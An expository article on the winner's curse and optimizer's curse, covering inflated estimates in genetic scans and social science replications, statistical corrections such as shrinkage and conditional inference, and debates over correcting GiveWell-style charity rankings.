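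Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 claim that attractive parents have more daughters. Among 2,972 Americans, 56 percent of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48 percent for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 and was statistically significant. But other research on the sex ratio at birth has mostly found differences of about one point or less, even for factors such as race and the parents' age. In a study of this size, only a difference above 6.5 points could be significant. If the true difference was one point, which Gelman and Carlin thought was far too high, a significant estimate would be 8 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time. If the true difference was 0.1 points, a significant estimate would be 77 times too large on average and would have the wrong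 sign nearly half the time.

The calculation requires a guess at the true effect, which has to come from outside the study because the study's own estimate is in doubt. Gelman and Carlin consider making this guess the hardest part. Gelman has since written that he values such calculations mainly for their rhetorical effect on how people design and read studies. Lakens (2025) found this surprising, because the 2014 article had recommended that researchers do the calculations both before and after collecting data. Replications don't need a guess, because they measure the effect again without requiring the new result to be significant.

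### Genome-wide scans

Genetics offers the most replications to study. In a genome-wide association study, researchers examine the DNA of thousands of people at up to a million or more places where it commonly differs. At each place, they test whether people who carry a particular variant are more likely to have a disease, or differ in a trait such as height. With so many tests, the ordinary significance threshold would let through tens of thousands of false results, so most researchers require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A result that strong would occur by chance only once in 20 million tests of variants with no effect. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* explains that these studies are mainly meant to find variants, and that estimating the size of their effects is secondary.

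The strict threshold, about 5.45 standard errors, keeps out false discoveries but inflates the estimates of true ones more. If a variant's true effect is 3 standard errors, the ordinary threshold exaggerates it by only about a tenth on average. The same variant passes the strict threshold less than 1 percent of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages 5.8 standard errors, almost twice the true effect. A scan can still find many such variants if enough of them exist.

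Harald Göring and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2001, in an older kind of scan that traces how stretches of DNA and a trait are inherited together in families. They showed that when a study has low statistical power, the estimated effect at a significant location is almost unrelated to the true effect. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson report in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (2023) that Göring's team thought statistical corrections were unsatisfactory and believed that only an independent sample could give an accurate estimate.

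In 2003 Kirk Lohmueller and colleagues reviewed 301 studies of 25 reported links between common variants and diseases. For 24 of the 25, the first report gave a higher odds ratio than the later studies. If first reports were as likely to be too low as too high, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than one in a million. Far more of the follow-up studies replicated the links than would be expected by chance, although many geneticists at the time suspected that most such links were false. For eight of the links, the follow-up studies gave significant support when pooled. These were probably real effects that the first studies had exaggerated, and later researchers who trusted the first estimates had often used samples too small to find them.

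Sebastian Zöllner and Jonathan Pritchard simulated genetic scans in 2007 to see how the exaggeration depends on power. Each simulated study had 400 people with a disease and 400 without, and they kept 100 significant studies at each of three levels of power. At 3 percent power, all 100 estimates were well above the true effect. At 54 percent, 93 were too high. At 97 percent, the estimates centred on the true effect.

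A scan for psoriasis, an inflammatory skin disease, shows the same thing with real patients. *The projack* compares ten of the scan's strongest results, from 1,350 patients and 1,400 other people, with a replication in 5,000 patients and 5,000 others. All ten odds ratios moved closer to 1. The highest, 2.78, dropped comparatively little, as one would expect of a strong effect, which would pass the threshold even with an unlucky error.

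The exaggeration makes replications fail when researchers use the first estimate to decide how many people they need. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if the true effect is half the estimate, the replication needs four times as many people. In the scans that Sun, Dimitromanolakis and colleagues analysed in *BR-squared*, correcting the first estimates raised the required sample more than fourfold.

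### How much of the drop in genetics is noise

Splitting one dataset gives the cleanest evidence on noise. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly divided participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, into three equal groups and treated one group as the first study of body mass index. They repeated this 100 times. A genetic variant's estimated effect was up to five times as large in the rounds where it passed the strict threshold as its average over all 100 rounds. For variants whose lowest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or less, the inflation was under 25 percent.

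The groups came from the same population and went through the same analysis, and no journal chose between their results, so selection on noise is the only plausible reason for the difference. The researchers also used the variants to estimate how body mass index affects heart disease, and the inflation didn't change the conclusion that a higher index is harmful.

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, asked whether noise could explain the replication record of a whole field. They started with 332 papers that reported genetic discoveries about traits such as height, along with attempts to replicate those discoveries in new samples. Only 100 of the papers gave enough information to check, and these covered 1,652 separate locations in the genome.

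| | Locations expected or found to replicate |
|---|---|
| Expected if the first estimates were accurate | 1,498 |
| Expected after correcting the estimates for selection | 888 |
| Actually replicated | 793 |

Selection on noise accounts for 610 of the 705 missing replications. The other 95 are too many to be due to chance, and Palmer and Pe'er traced them to two causes. Some papers tried to replicate their discoveries in people from another continent. Others reported only the largest sample size for any variant, though many variants were tested in far fewer people, so the replications seemed to have more statistical power than they did.

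In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected estimates implied that 458 of 707 locations would replicate, and 457 did. Dropping so many papers could have made a good match easier to get, but random selections of results with similar power did not match as well. When Palmer and Pe'er put the wrong sample sizes back into the calculation for the same 39 papers, the predictions no longer matched the results.

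That is unusually strong evidence for the arithmetic, but it covers only the minority of papers with good reporting. Publication may also have affected which replications could be counted. Papers in the most prestigious journals replicated more often than predicted, perhaps because those journals preferred papers whose replications had gone well.

Ancestry matters partly because the variant a scan detects often doesn't affect the trait itself. It may lie close to a variant that does, and people tend to inherit the two together. In a population with a different history, the two may be inherited together less often, and the association then weakens or disappears. A simpler reason, given in *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics*, is that a variant common in one population may be rare in another, so a study of the second population has less power even if the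 variant has the same effect.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, built a model that estimates noise and real differences together. On average, the share of a first estimate that should survive in the replication is

σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_c² + 1/N),

where σ_g² is the variance of the true genetic effects, σ_c² is the variance of whatever was peculiar to the first study, and 1/N is the noise in a study of N people. Without the middle term, this is the reliability ratio again. A larger first study reduces the noise but not the peculiarities, so effects can still shrink on replication when the first study was huge.

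Zou and colleagues applied the model to 100 genetic studies and found that the importance of such peculiarities varied widely. In one study of height, noise alone explained most of the replication results. In a study of height in African American women, only 18 percent of the variants replicated, and most of the results fell outside the range that noise could explain.

### Large replication projects in social science

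In psychology and the other social sciences, effects usually shrink more when studies are replicated, and the drops are harder to explain. Since 2014, teams have repeated hundreds of studies, in projects that include those of the Open Science Collaboration and the Many Labs groups in psychology and two by Colin Camerer and colleagues in economics and social science. About half of the well-powered replications found a significant effect in the original direction, and replication effects averaged about half the size of the originals.

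The largest recent project belongs to SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Some teams recruited new participants, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not used.

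Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated by the usual test, which is a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The team's other tests gave figures from 29 to 75 percent. Effect sizes can be compared without choosing a test of success. The median effect, measured as a correlation (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. About 80 percent of the papers had a smaller effect when replicated.

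Tyner and colleagues report that the replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect an effect as large as the original. If the original estimate was inflated, the power to detect the true effect was lower. A replication with the median sample of 545 people has only about a 65 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects, as in Lohmueller's genetic studies.

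By a rough calculation, the significance threshold could cause about half of the drop in correlation from 0.25 to 0.10. The median original study had 206 participants. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has about a 30 percent chance of a significant result, and the average significant estimate is about 0.18, roughly halfway between 0.10 and 0.25. The true share could be well above or below half, because real studies vary in size and in the effects being studied, and smaller studies exaggerate more.

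When the replicators used existing data, the median correlation fell only from 0.13 to 0.10, compared with a fall from 0.28 to 0.11 when they collected new data. This fits selection on noise, because low original estimates leave less room for inflation. But a second survey may also resemble the first more closely than a new experiment resembles an old one, which would leave fewer real differences between the studies to change the result.

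Medical research has had similar disappointments. Zimmer (2026), reporting on SCORE for the *New York Times*, mentions an earlier project that repeated 50 cancer experiments on animals and human cells, of which fewer than half held up. Ioannidis describes a test based on 70 genes that predicted with almost perfect accuracy which breast cancers would spread, and did so again in 19 further patients. The test did far less well in a later group of 307 women, where it still identified 90 percent of the patients who did badly but only 40 percent of those who did well.

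### Telling noise from publication bias, flexible analysis and real differences

Publication bias is one way that selection on noise happens, rather than an alternative to it. If journals print only significant results, the formula above applies to what they print. Geneticists running a genome-wide scan state their threshold and how many variants they tested, but nobody knows how many failed psychology studies went unpublished.

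Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, and they tried to measure how much selection this had added. They recorded every finding in 200 papers, significant or not. Of the 3,066 findings, 90 percent were significant, so the team's rule excluded few of them. Most of the selection had probably happened before publication.

Flexible analysis adds a different kind of error. Researchers have to decide whom to exclude, what to adjust for and how to classify doubtful cases, and they may report the version with the strongest result. Ioannidis tried this on a made-up study of 250 people with an odds ratio of 2.10. By changing a few choices, including how to classify five people, he got odds ratios from 1.48 to 2.88. This can happen without dishonesty, and a formula that assumes one analysis per study will underestimate the inflation. There is evidence that researchers choose analyses this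 way. In a sample of 379 epidemiological studies, those with weaker effects tended to compare more extreme groups, such as the highest and lowest levels of exposure, which made the effects look larger.

Some of the SCORE results are hard to explain by noise. About 10 percent of the papers had a significant replication in the opposite direction. Chance would produce this in only 2.5 percent of papers if the true effects were zero, and in even fewer if the original directions were right. An original study can get the direction wrong by chance, but Gelman and Carlin show that this is common only when power is below about 10 percent. Many of these cases seem more likely to come from differences between the two studies or mistakes in one of them. In genetics too, *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001), which combined 370 studies of 36 associations, found that results often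 differed between studies by more than chance would explain.

A single replication can't separate these causes, because each can make the second estimate smaller. Researchers can isolate noise by splitting one dataset at random, as in the UK Biobank experiment. They can measure the effect of flexible analysis by giving the same data to several analysts. The Center for Open Science lists a 2026 SCORE paper by Balazs Aczel and colleagues on how much results depend on the choice of analysis. Many laboratories can test how much populations differ by running the same procedure at the same time and checking whether their results vary more than their sample sizes would predict.

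Publication bias is harder to measure afterwards because the unpublished studies are unavailable. It disappears if journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result. If the researchers also choose their analysis in advance, the first estimate no longer depends on a lucky error, and a later drop would have to come from chance or a real difference between the studies.

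## Statistical corrections and tests of how well they work

A replication gives an estimate unaffected by luck in the first study, but someone who has to fund a charity or launch a website feature this month can't wait for one. They can correct the winning score instead. Some corrections need a prior, some need extra data, and others estimate how much selection alone inflates the winning score.

### Correcting with a prior

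Smith and Winkler propose replacing each score with its posterior mean, using the regression formula. The formula requires the mean of the true values, m, their standard deviation, σ_V, and the standard deviation of the errors, σ_X. The measurements usually give some idea of σ_X, but evaluators have to estimate m and σ_V from experience with similar options.

Suppose an evaluator scores five charitable programmes at 210, 120, 90, 50 and 30 lives saved per million dollars. The errors have a standard deviation of 50, and the evaluator believes the true values do too, so r is 0.5. If the evaluator is certain that such programmes save 40 lives on average, the estimate for the top programme drops from 210 to 125, halfway to 40.

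But the five scores average 100, which suggests that 40 is too low. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version allows for this by treating m as uncertain and giving it a prior of its own. If that prior has a mean of m₀ and a standard deviation of ω, and the n scores average ū, the best guess at m becomes

m̂ = w·ū + (1 − w)·m₀, where w = ω² / (ω² + (σ_V² + σ_X²)/n).

The evaluator then shrinks the scores toward m̂. An evaluator who expected a mean of 40, with a standard deviation of 50, gets a w of 0.71 and an m̂ of 83, so the estimate for the top programme is 146. An evaluator with no idea of the mean sets w to one, shrinks toward 100 and gets an estimate of 155.

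Here, good results for the other four programmes make it more plausible that the first one is good too. In the earlier drug compound example, the other scores did not affect the winner's estimate, because the company already knew the prior.

### Learning the prior from the scores

*Empirical Bayes* methods also estimate the spread of the true values from the scores. The scores vary partly because the options differ and partly because of error, so an evaluator who knows the variance of the errors can subtract it from the variance of the scores.

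The best-known version is the James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. In the form that shrinks toward the group average, it replaces each score u with

ū + (1 − (n − 3)σ_X²/S)·(u − ū),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their average. The term (n − 3)σ_X²/S estimates 1 − r, the share of the variance that comes from error. It has n − 3 in it because, when scores are normal with variance σ_U², the average of 1/S is 1/((n − 3)σ_U²).

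The five scores differ from their average by 110, 20, −10, −50 and −70, so S is 20,000. The multiplier is 1 − 2 × 2,500/20,000, or 0.75. *Valuing Winners* estimates the multiplier more directly, by subtracting the error variance of 2,500 from the sample variance of the scores (20,000/4, or 5,000). That leaves 2,500 as the variance of the true values, so the multiplier is 2,500/5,000, or 0.5.

| Score | James–Stein estimate | Estimate from the sample variance |
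|---|---|---|
| 210 | 182.5 | 155 |
| 120 | 115 | 110 |
| 90 | 92.5 | 95 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 75 |
| 30 | 47.5 | 65 |

Two reasonable methods give estimates for the top programme that differ by 27.5 lives, because five scores provide little information about the spread of true values. If r is really 0.5, the James–Stein multiplier calculated from five scores will be below 0.06 one time in ten and above 0.87 one time in ten. With 30 scores, those limits narrow to 0.32 and 0.65. A negative multiplier is usually set to zero, which gives every option the same estimate.

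James and Stein's result doesn't require a prior. With four or more options and independent normal errors of equal, known variance, this estimator has a lower total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. But the guarantee applies only to the total, so the estimate for a particular option can get worse. *Valuing Winners* warns that if one option really is far better than the rest, shrinkage will make its estimate too low.

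Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, applies to true values with any distribution, provided the errors are normal:

E[V | U = u] = u + σ_X² · (d/du) ln f(u).

Here f(u) is the density of scores at u, or how common scores near u are. If the density is falling at u, there are more options just below u than just above, so an option that scores u is more likely to have had a lucky error than an unlucky one. A steeper fall means a larger correction. The formula follows from the shape of the normal curve. At u, a normal curve centred on v has a slope equal to its height times −(u − v)/σ_X². Averaging over all the true values that could have produced a score of u gives f′(u) = −f(u)·(u − E[V | U = u])/σ_X², which rearranges to the formula.

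For the five programmes, an evaluator could fit a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a variance of 5,000. At a score of 210, the slope of the curve's logarithm is −110/5,000, or −0.022. Multiplying this slope by 2,500 gives a correction of −55 and an estimate of 155, matching the table's last column.

With hundreds or thousands of scores, the evaluator can estimate the actual shape of f, which may give very different results from assuming a normal prior. Suppose that 90 percent of programmes are worth exactly zero, and the true values of the rest are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 300. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, a score of 100 has an expected true value of only 11, because it probably belongs to a worthless programme with a lucky error. A score of 200 is unlikely to come from a worthless programme, and its expected true value is 190. A normal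 prior with the same overall variance would give estimates of 78 and 157, so the first would be much too high and the second too low.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) found this problem in research on where poor American children have the best prospects. Other economists had estimated the adult incomes of children from each small census area and shrunk the estimates with a normal prior. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on these data, picking the areas with the highest estimates in each of 50 metropolitan regions. Shrinkage reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it, because the true values weren't normally distributed. The ranges meant to contain the true value did so only 1 percent of the time in one region and just over 80 percent of the time in the best region. They tended to do worse where the normal curve fitted less well.

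### Bayesian hybrid shrinkage at Meta

Researchers at Meta developed Bayesian hybrid shrinkage to avoid shrinking exceptional results too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* describes the method, which starts from τ, the variance of true effects in past experiments, and adjusts it for the size of each new result. If the prior mean is zero and the measured effect is u, the method uses a prior variance of (u² + τ)/4. The prior is therefore wider for larger measured effects, so the method shrinks them proportionally less.

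The table compares this with ordinary shrinkage when true effects in past experiments had a standard deviation of one standard error.

| Measured effect (standard errors) | After ordinary shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

The method uses the same measurement twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, so a lucky error also weakens the correction meant to remove it. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did better than hybrid shrinkage when its prior was exactly right, but hybrid shrinkage did better when the prior mean was far off or when true effects had heavy tails. With very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction.

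The researchers also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated with new users. The raw estimates differed from the replications by an average of 0.128 percentage points. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this difference to 0.112 points, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it to 0.101, which is 21 percent lower than for the raw estimates. The replications also contain errors that no correction could predict, so the methods probably reduced the error in the first estimates by more than these figures suggest.

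It is less clear how much of this improvement came from removing the winner's curse. In the 2025 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, the uncorrected 90 percent intervals had 92 percent coverage on the same experiments, so selection apparently had not distorted them much. Shrinkage makes a collection of noisy estimates more accurate even without selection, which may account for most of the gain.

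### Measuring the winner again

Measuring the winner again independently removes the overestimate without requiring a prior. An evaluator who can't collect more data can split the existing data in two, using one part to pick the winner and the other to estimate its value, but then has less data for each task.

*Valuing Winners* gives a formula for the average loss from sometimes picking the worse of two treatments. If their true values differ by Δ and the measured difference has a standard error of s, the average loss is Δ·Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. Choosing with half the data multiplies s by √2. If Δ is twice the standard error with all the data, halving the data raises the chance of a wrong choice from 2.3 to 7.9 percent.

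With many options the loss can be substantial. In the earlier example of 30 programmes, an evaluator who used only half the evidence to choose would have errors of 71 lives instead of 50, and would pick a programme worth 167 lives on average instead of 183. Andrews and colleagues found a larger loss in simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 sites, where choosing the best site with half the data reduced the average effect at the chosen site by more than 25 percent.

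Cross-fitting recovers some of the information lost by splitting the data. The evaluator chooses an option with the first half of the data and estimates its value with the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. But if the evaluator chooses a different option each time, the average mixes the values of two options.

An evaluator who can take new measurements often does better to choose using all the existing data and then remeasure only the winner. The choice is as good as it would have been without a correction, and this requires one new measurement instead of 30.

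### Correcting for having won

Andrews and colleagues developed a method that needs neither a prior nor new data. It estimates the winning option's true value using the distribution of that option's score, given that it won. With two options and independent normal errors, this distribution is a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because the winner must have scored higher. The estimate is the true value at which the observed score would be the median of the cut-off curve, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The ends of a 95 percent confidence interval are the true values at which the observed score would be at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

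When the errors have a standard deviation of one, the results depend heavily on how far the winner's score is above the runner-up's. All figures below are distances from the runner-up's score.

| Winner's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | −2.9 to 2.9 |
| 0.1 | −6.7 | −36.8 to 1.1 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, because it would have won even with a somewhat unlucky error. In a near tie, the correction can be implausibly large. A score just above the runner-up's is what one would expect if an option with a low true value won by luck, but it does little to show how low that value is. True values 5 and 30 units below the runner-up's score fit it almost equally well. Andrews and colleagues note that the average length of these confidence intervals is infinite.

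*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) makes the weakness easier to see. Suppose a company tests several independent treatments and wants to know whether the one with the smallest p-value has any effect. If that treatment has no effect, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the next-smallest p-value. To keep the risk of a false positive at 10 percent, the company can call the treatment effective only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the next-smallest. A second good treatment makes this test harder to pass. If the two smallest p-values are 0.001 and 0.0012, the best treatment fails, although either result would be strong evidence on its own.

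Andrews and colleagues usually recommend a hybrid method. They first calculate wide intervals that are very likely to contain the true values of all the options at once, then apply the correction for winning only within the winner's interval. This prevents the extreme results in the last row of the table. But the hybrid intervals contain the winner's true value 95 percent of the time only on average over all the options that might win. If a poor option wins by a fluke, they can miss its true value much more often.

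By the raw estimates in the neighbourhood data, children from low-income families who grew up in the areas selected as best ranked 12.25 percentile points higher in adult income than those from a typical area where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid estimate of this gap was 10.27 points, and the fully conditional estimate was 8.19. The average interval was 1.13 points wide for the raw method, 3.58 for the hybrid and 21.46 for the conditional. The conditional intervals were too wide to be much use, but the hybrid ones still showed that the selected areas were better on average.

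The JOBSTART job-training trial shows how a correction can rule out the winner's curse as an explanation for a disappointing replication. The programme had little measurable effect on earnings at 12 of its 13 sites, but in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years of the study. The US Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

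In simulations based on the trial, the raw estimate for the winning site was too high about 85 percent of the time. But when Andrews and colleagues corrected the actual San Jose estimate, it hardly changed, so they concluded that selection alone could not explain the failure. San Jose had also done well in a separate trial, and they suggest that its programme may have depended on local connections with employers. Their conclusion is slightly less certain because the original standard errors no longer exist and the researchers had to reconstruct them.

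*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid method still assumes normal errors whose sizes and correlations the user knows or can estimate. The hybrid method's intervals also stay slightly too wide when there is an obvious winner. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, instead add some randomness to the choice of winners. A small difference in scores then no longer fully determines the winner, so the selection uses up less of the information in the data. They report shorter intervals than existing methods give, and choices almost as good as those from taking the highest scores.

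### Better estimates and better choices

None of these methods necessarily improves the choice itself. Conditional inference takes the winner as given, and splitting the data makes the choice worse. Shrinkage reorders the options only if their errors or priors differ, as with the grounded and speculative programmes.

*Valuing Winners* compared the main corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. No method beat the raw scores at choosing the better treatment, because the raw scores use all the data. Cross-fitting was best at removing bias from the winner's estimate when the treatments were equal or moderately different. When one treatment was much better, the raw score was already accurate and correcting it mostly added noise.

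The best method also depends on what kind of error matters. An unbiased estimate can be far off in either direction, and a slightly biased one with less noise can be closer to the truth. In simulations based on data from Optimizely, a platform for website tests, cross-fitting was best at removing bias, while empirical Bayes gave the lowest squared error. The extra noise from a correction can also lead a company to keep a worse website if it switches only when it is confident that the new version is better.

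Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, tried to change how the option is chosen instead of correcting its estimate afterwards. They used data from an experiment in which about 680,000 pharmacy customers received either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. They trained a model on 70 percent of the customers and used it to choose the message that looked best for each person. The model predicted that this policy would raise the vaccination rate by 20 percent, but the estimated increase among the remaining customers was 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant.

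The estimate was noisy because few of those customers had happened to receive the message the policy would have chosen for them. Bastani and colleagues looked for policies that would raise vaccination and be easy to test. Their method keeps some of the original randomness. For each person, it raises the chance of sending the messages that look best, but more cautiously where outcomes are uncertain. This makes more of the old data relevant to the new policy.

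One of these policies also had an estimated increase of 3.5 percent, but this time the result was statistically significant. The model still greatly overestimated the benefits of these policies. A more cautious policy had an estimated gain only half as large, but it was significant at the stricter 99 percent level.

### How corrections fail

A prior with the wrong shape can leave some of the overestimate in place, as in the neighbourhood study.

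Mistakes about the size of the errors are just as harmful. If the errors for the five programmes really have a standard deviation of 70 instead of 50, the James–Stein multiplier should be 0.51, and the estimate for the top programme should be 156 instead of 182.5. Evaluators are likely to underestimate the errors, because the standard error from an experiment includes only chance differences between participants and leaves out errors from wrong assumptions, for example about what a programme would cost in another country.

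When the options share some of their error, an evaluator who treats the errors as independent has the opposite problem and shrinks the estimates too much. If half of the error variance is common to all five programmes, the multiplier should be 0.875 and the top estimate should be 196.

New measurements remove only errors that change from one measurement to the next. If a programme had the highest score partly because its staff overcounted the lives it saved, they will probably overcount again in a second evaluation, and the second score will seem to confirm the first.

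The right correction for heavy-tailed scores depends on what causes the heavy tails. If a few options really are exceptional, the evaluator should shrink extreme scores less, as hybrid shrinkage does. If a few errors are extreme, perhaps because a website recorded some purchases twice, the evaluator should shrink extreme scores more. The scores alone may look the same in both cases. Hybrid shrinkage and Tweedie's formula assume normal errors, so both can leave a score produced by a recording fault almost unchanged.

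A correction can also go wrong if it leaves out part of the selection. The Meta researchers simulated a company that launches a feature only if it improves both clicks and revenue, and then estimates only the effect on revenue. When true effects on the two measures were strongly related, ordinary shrinkage made the revenue estimates much too low because it didn't use the good result for clicks, which was evidence that the effect on revenue was real.

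Held-out data no longer gives an unbiased estimate once someone uses it to choose among options. If a company tests ten equally good policies on the same held-out customers and reports the best result, that result will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, assuming independent errors. The same bias builds up more gradually when analysts check a model on held-out data, change it and check it again. Bastani and colleagues advise choosing a single policy before looking at the test results. In the vaccination study, however, they identify their significant policy partly by the fact that it passed the test, so the 3.5 percent figure may be a little too high.

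## Disputes over correcting charity rankings and risk estimates

People have argued about how to correct charity rankings and estimates of extinction risk, and about whether such corrections are possible at all. A company that tests a website feature can check a correction by running the test again, but charity evaluators can seldom run a similar check, and nobody can run one for an estimate of how likely humanity is to go extinct.

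### How strongly to discount a very high estimate

Some donors estimate how much good each charity does per dollar, often from rough guesses, and give to the one with the highest estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that this is a mistake even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. He argued that donors should adjust each estimate toward a prior, and adjust rough estimates the most.

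One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a site that rates each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, a restaurant with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky used the normal model. Suppose that the value of a donor's possible actions has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that one action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X. The reliability ratio is then 1/(1 + X²), and the expected value of the action is

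X/(X² + 1).

Karnofsky contrasted this with a common shortcut, in which people assume a claim is 99.99 percent likely to be worthless and multiply the claimed value by 0.0001.

| Claimed value, X | Value after the shortcut | Value after Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A large enough claim still ranks above everything else under the shortcut, even though the shortcut looks severe. With Karnofsky's adjustment, by contrast, any claim above 1 is worth less the larger it gets. He used this to answer the puzzle of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if refused.

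The result assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim and that the prior is normal, which makes huge true values practically impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord, who was working with the donors' group Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting but rejected a normal prior for cases like the mugging. He added that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries doesn't quite fit the usual curves, since some programmes do harm and others save money. If large true values follow a power law, which falls off much more slowly than a normal curve, and errors multiply the truth instead of adding to it, the right correction is a flat discount that divides every large claim by about the same number, though 0.0001 might still be the wrong size.

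A charity evaluator also has no equivalent of the 3.66-star average. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity belongs with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and pointed out that nobody knows the average for any of these groups. David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much depends on such choices. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm disease, saves a life for about $100. He assumed this figure described a charity in the top 5 percent, then calculated a typical charity's cost per life saved.

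| Ratio of costs across the middle 95% of charities | Typical cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | $260 |
| 100 to 1 | $670 |
| 1,000 to 1 | $1,700 |
| 10,000 to 1 | $4,500 |

Barry thought Giving What We Can's beliefs were close to those in the first row and GiveWell's were close to those in the last. If so, the two groups could read the same study and expect costs that differed by a factor of 17.

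Karnofsky concluded that evaluators can rarely calculate the adjustment reasonably. He preferred to state an intuitive judgment openly and let others challenge it, and to choose charities with strong evidence over those with higher but less reliable estimates.

### Smith's objection to invented priors

Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years and, for most of that time, was mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), he accepted that the correction may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and carefully measured results. Most charities have neither, and some causes are too new for anyone to have collected the data.

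Smith borrowed the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It describes a solution that looks simple but is harder than the original problem, often because it requires something people don't have. In this case, people lack the prior that the correction requires. Smith described trying to estimate the probability that scientists would learn to emulate a whole human brain within his lifetime. He first thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. He called such figures "hazy probabilities" and doubted that they belong in the same calculation as the odds of a coin toss.

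Smith also thought Karnofsky's position was inconsistent, because anyone who can draw their prior as a curve can do the calculation, no matter how poorly they can justify the curve. If Karnofsky couldn't do the calculation, Smith argued, his intuitions were probably not a prior, and he was recommending ordinary critical thinking but describing it in mathematical terms.

Smith offered no formula of his own, but suggested favouring programmes that look good under several different models, such as distributing insecticide-treated bed nets. Randomized trials show that nets reduce deaths, national figures tend to show malaria falling after nets are handed out, and separate studies support each step from killing mosquitoes to preventing cases. He also recommended surveying experts, learning more about a subject before putting numbers on it, and funding some programmes with quick, measurable results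 to find out which models work.

Some readers answered that this advice would improve any estimate and had no special connection with the optimizer's curse. Others pointed out that an evaluator who picks the programme favoured by the most models will tend to pick one that several models happen to overrate, so the curse returns in another form. One critic argued that people who act under uncertainty have a prior whether or not they write it down, and that writing it down at least allows a correction. titotal later argued similarly that ranking programmes by gut feeling adds another source of error, which makes the overestimate larger.

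Smith's defenders replied that Smith and Winkler's proof doesn't help anyone choose a prior, and that an evaluator with the wrong prior can follow the procedure perfectly and still be disappointed. Both sides were right, since these objections concerned the inputs and the other side was defending the arithmetic. They disagreed about whether a calculation with a poor prior is better than no calculation, and neither side had the results needed to answer that question.

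### GiveWell and deworming

When a reader asked Smith for an actual mistake, he named mass deworming in places where almost all infections are light cases of roundworm or whipworm. Light infections cause few measurable symptoms. The case for treating them rests on follow-ups to a single experiment, in which children who received deworming drugs earned much more as adults. Smith doubted this argument because the children had far heavier infections than is typical today, the researchers had assigned the treatment in an unusual way, and no measured improvement in health could easily explain the rise in income.

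GiveWell told readers that the optimizer's curse seemed a real threat. It had looked for a way to adjust its models but found nothing promising, so it relied on closer scrutiny. For deworming, it had asked its adviser David Roodman to review the evidence independently, consulted sceptical researchers and paid for studies that could prove it wrong.

The value of this scrutiny depends on whether it adds new data. A new study works like a second measurement of the winner. A review of the old experiment can find mistakes in the analysis, but it relies on results from the same children, so if they happened to do well by chance, that luck will still be in the data.

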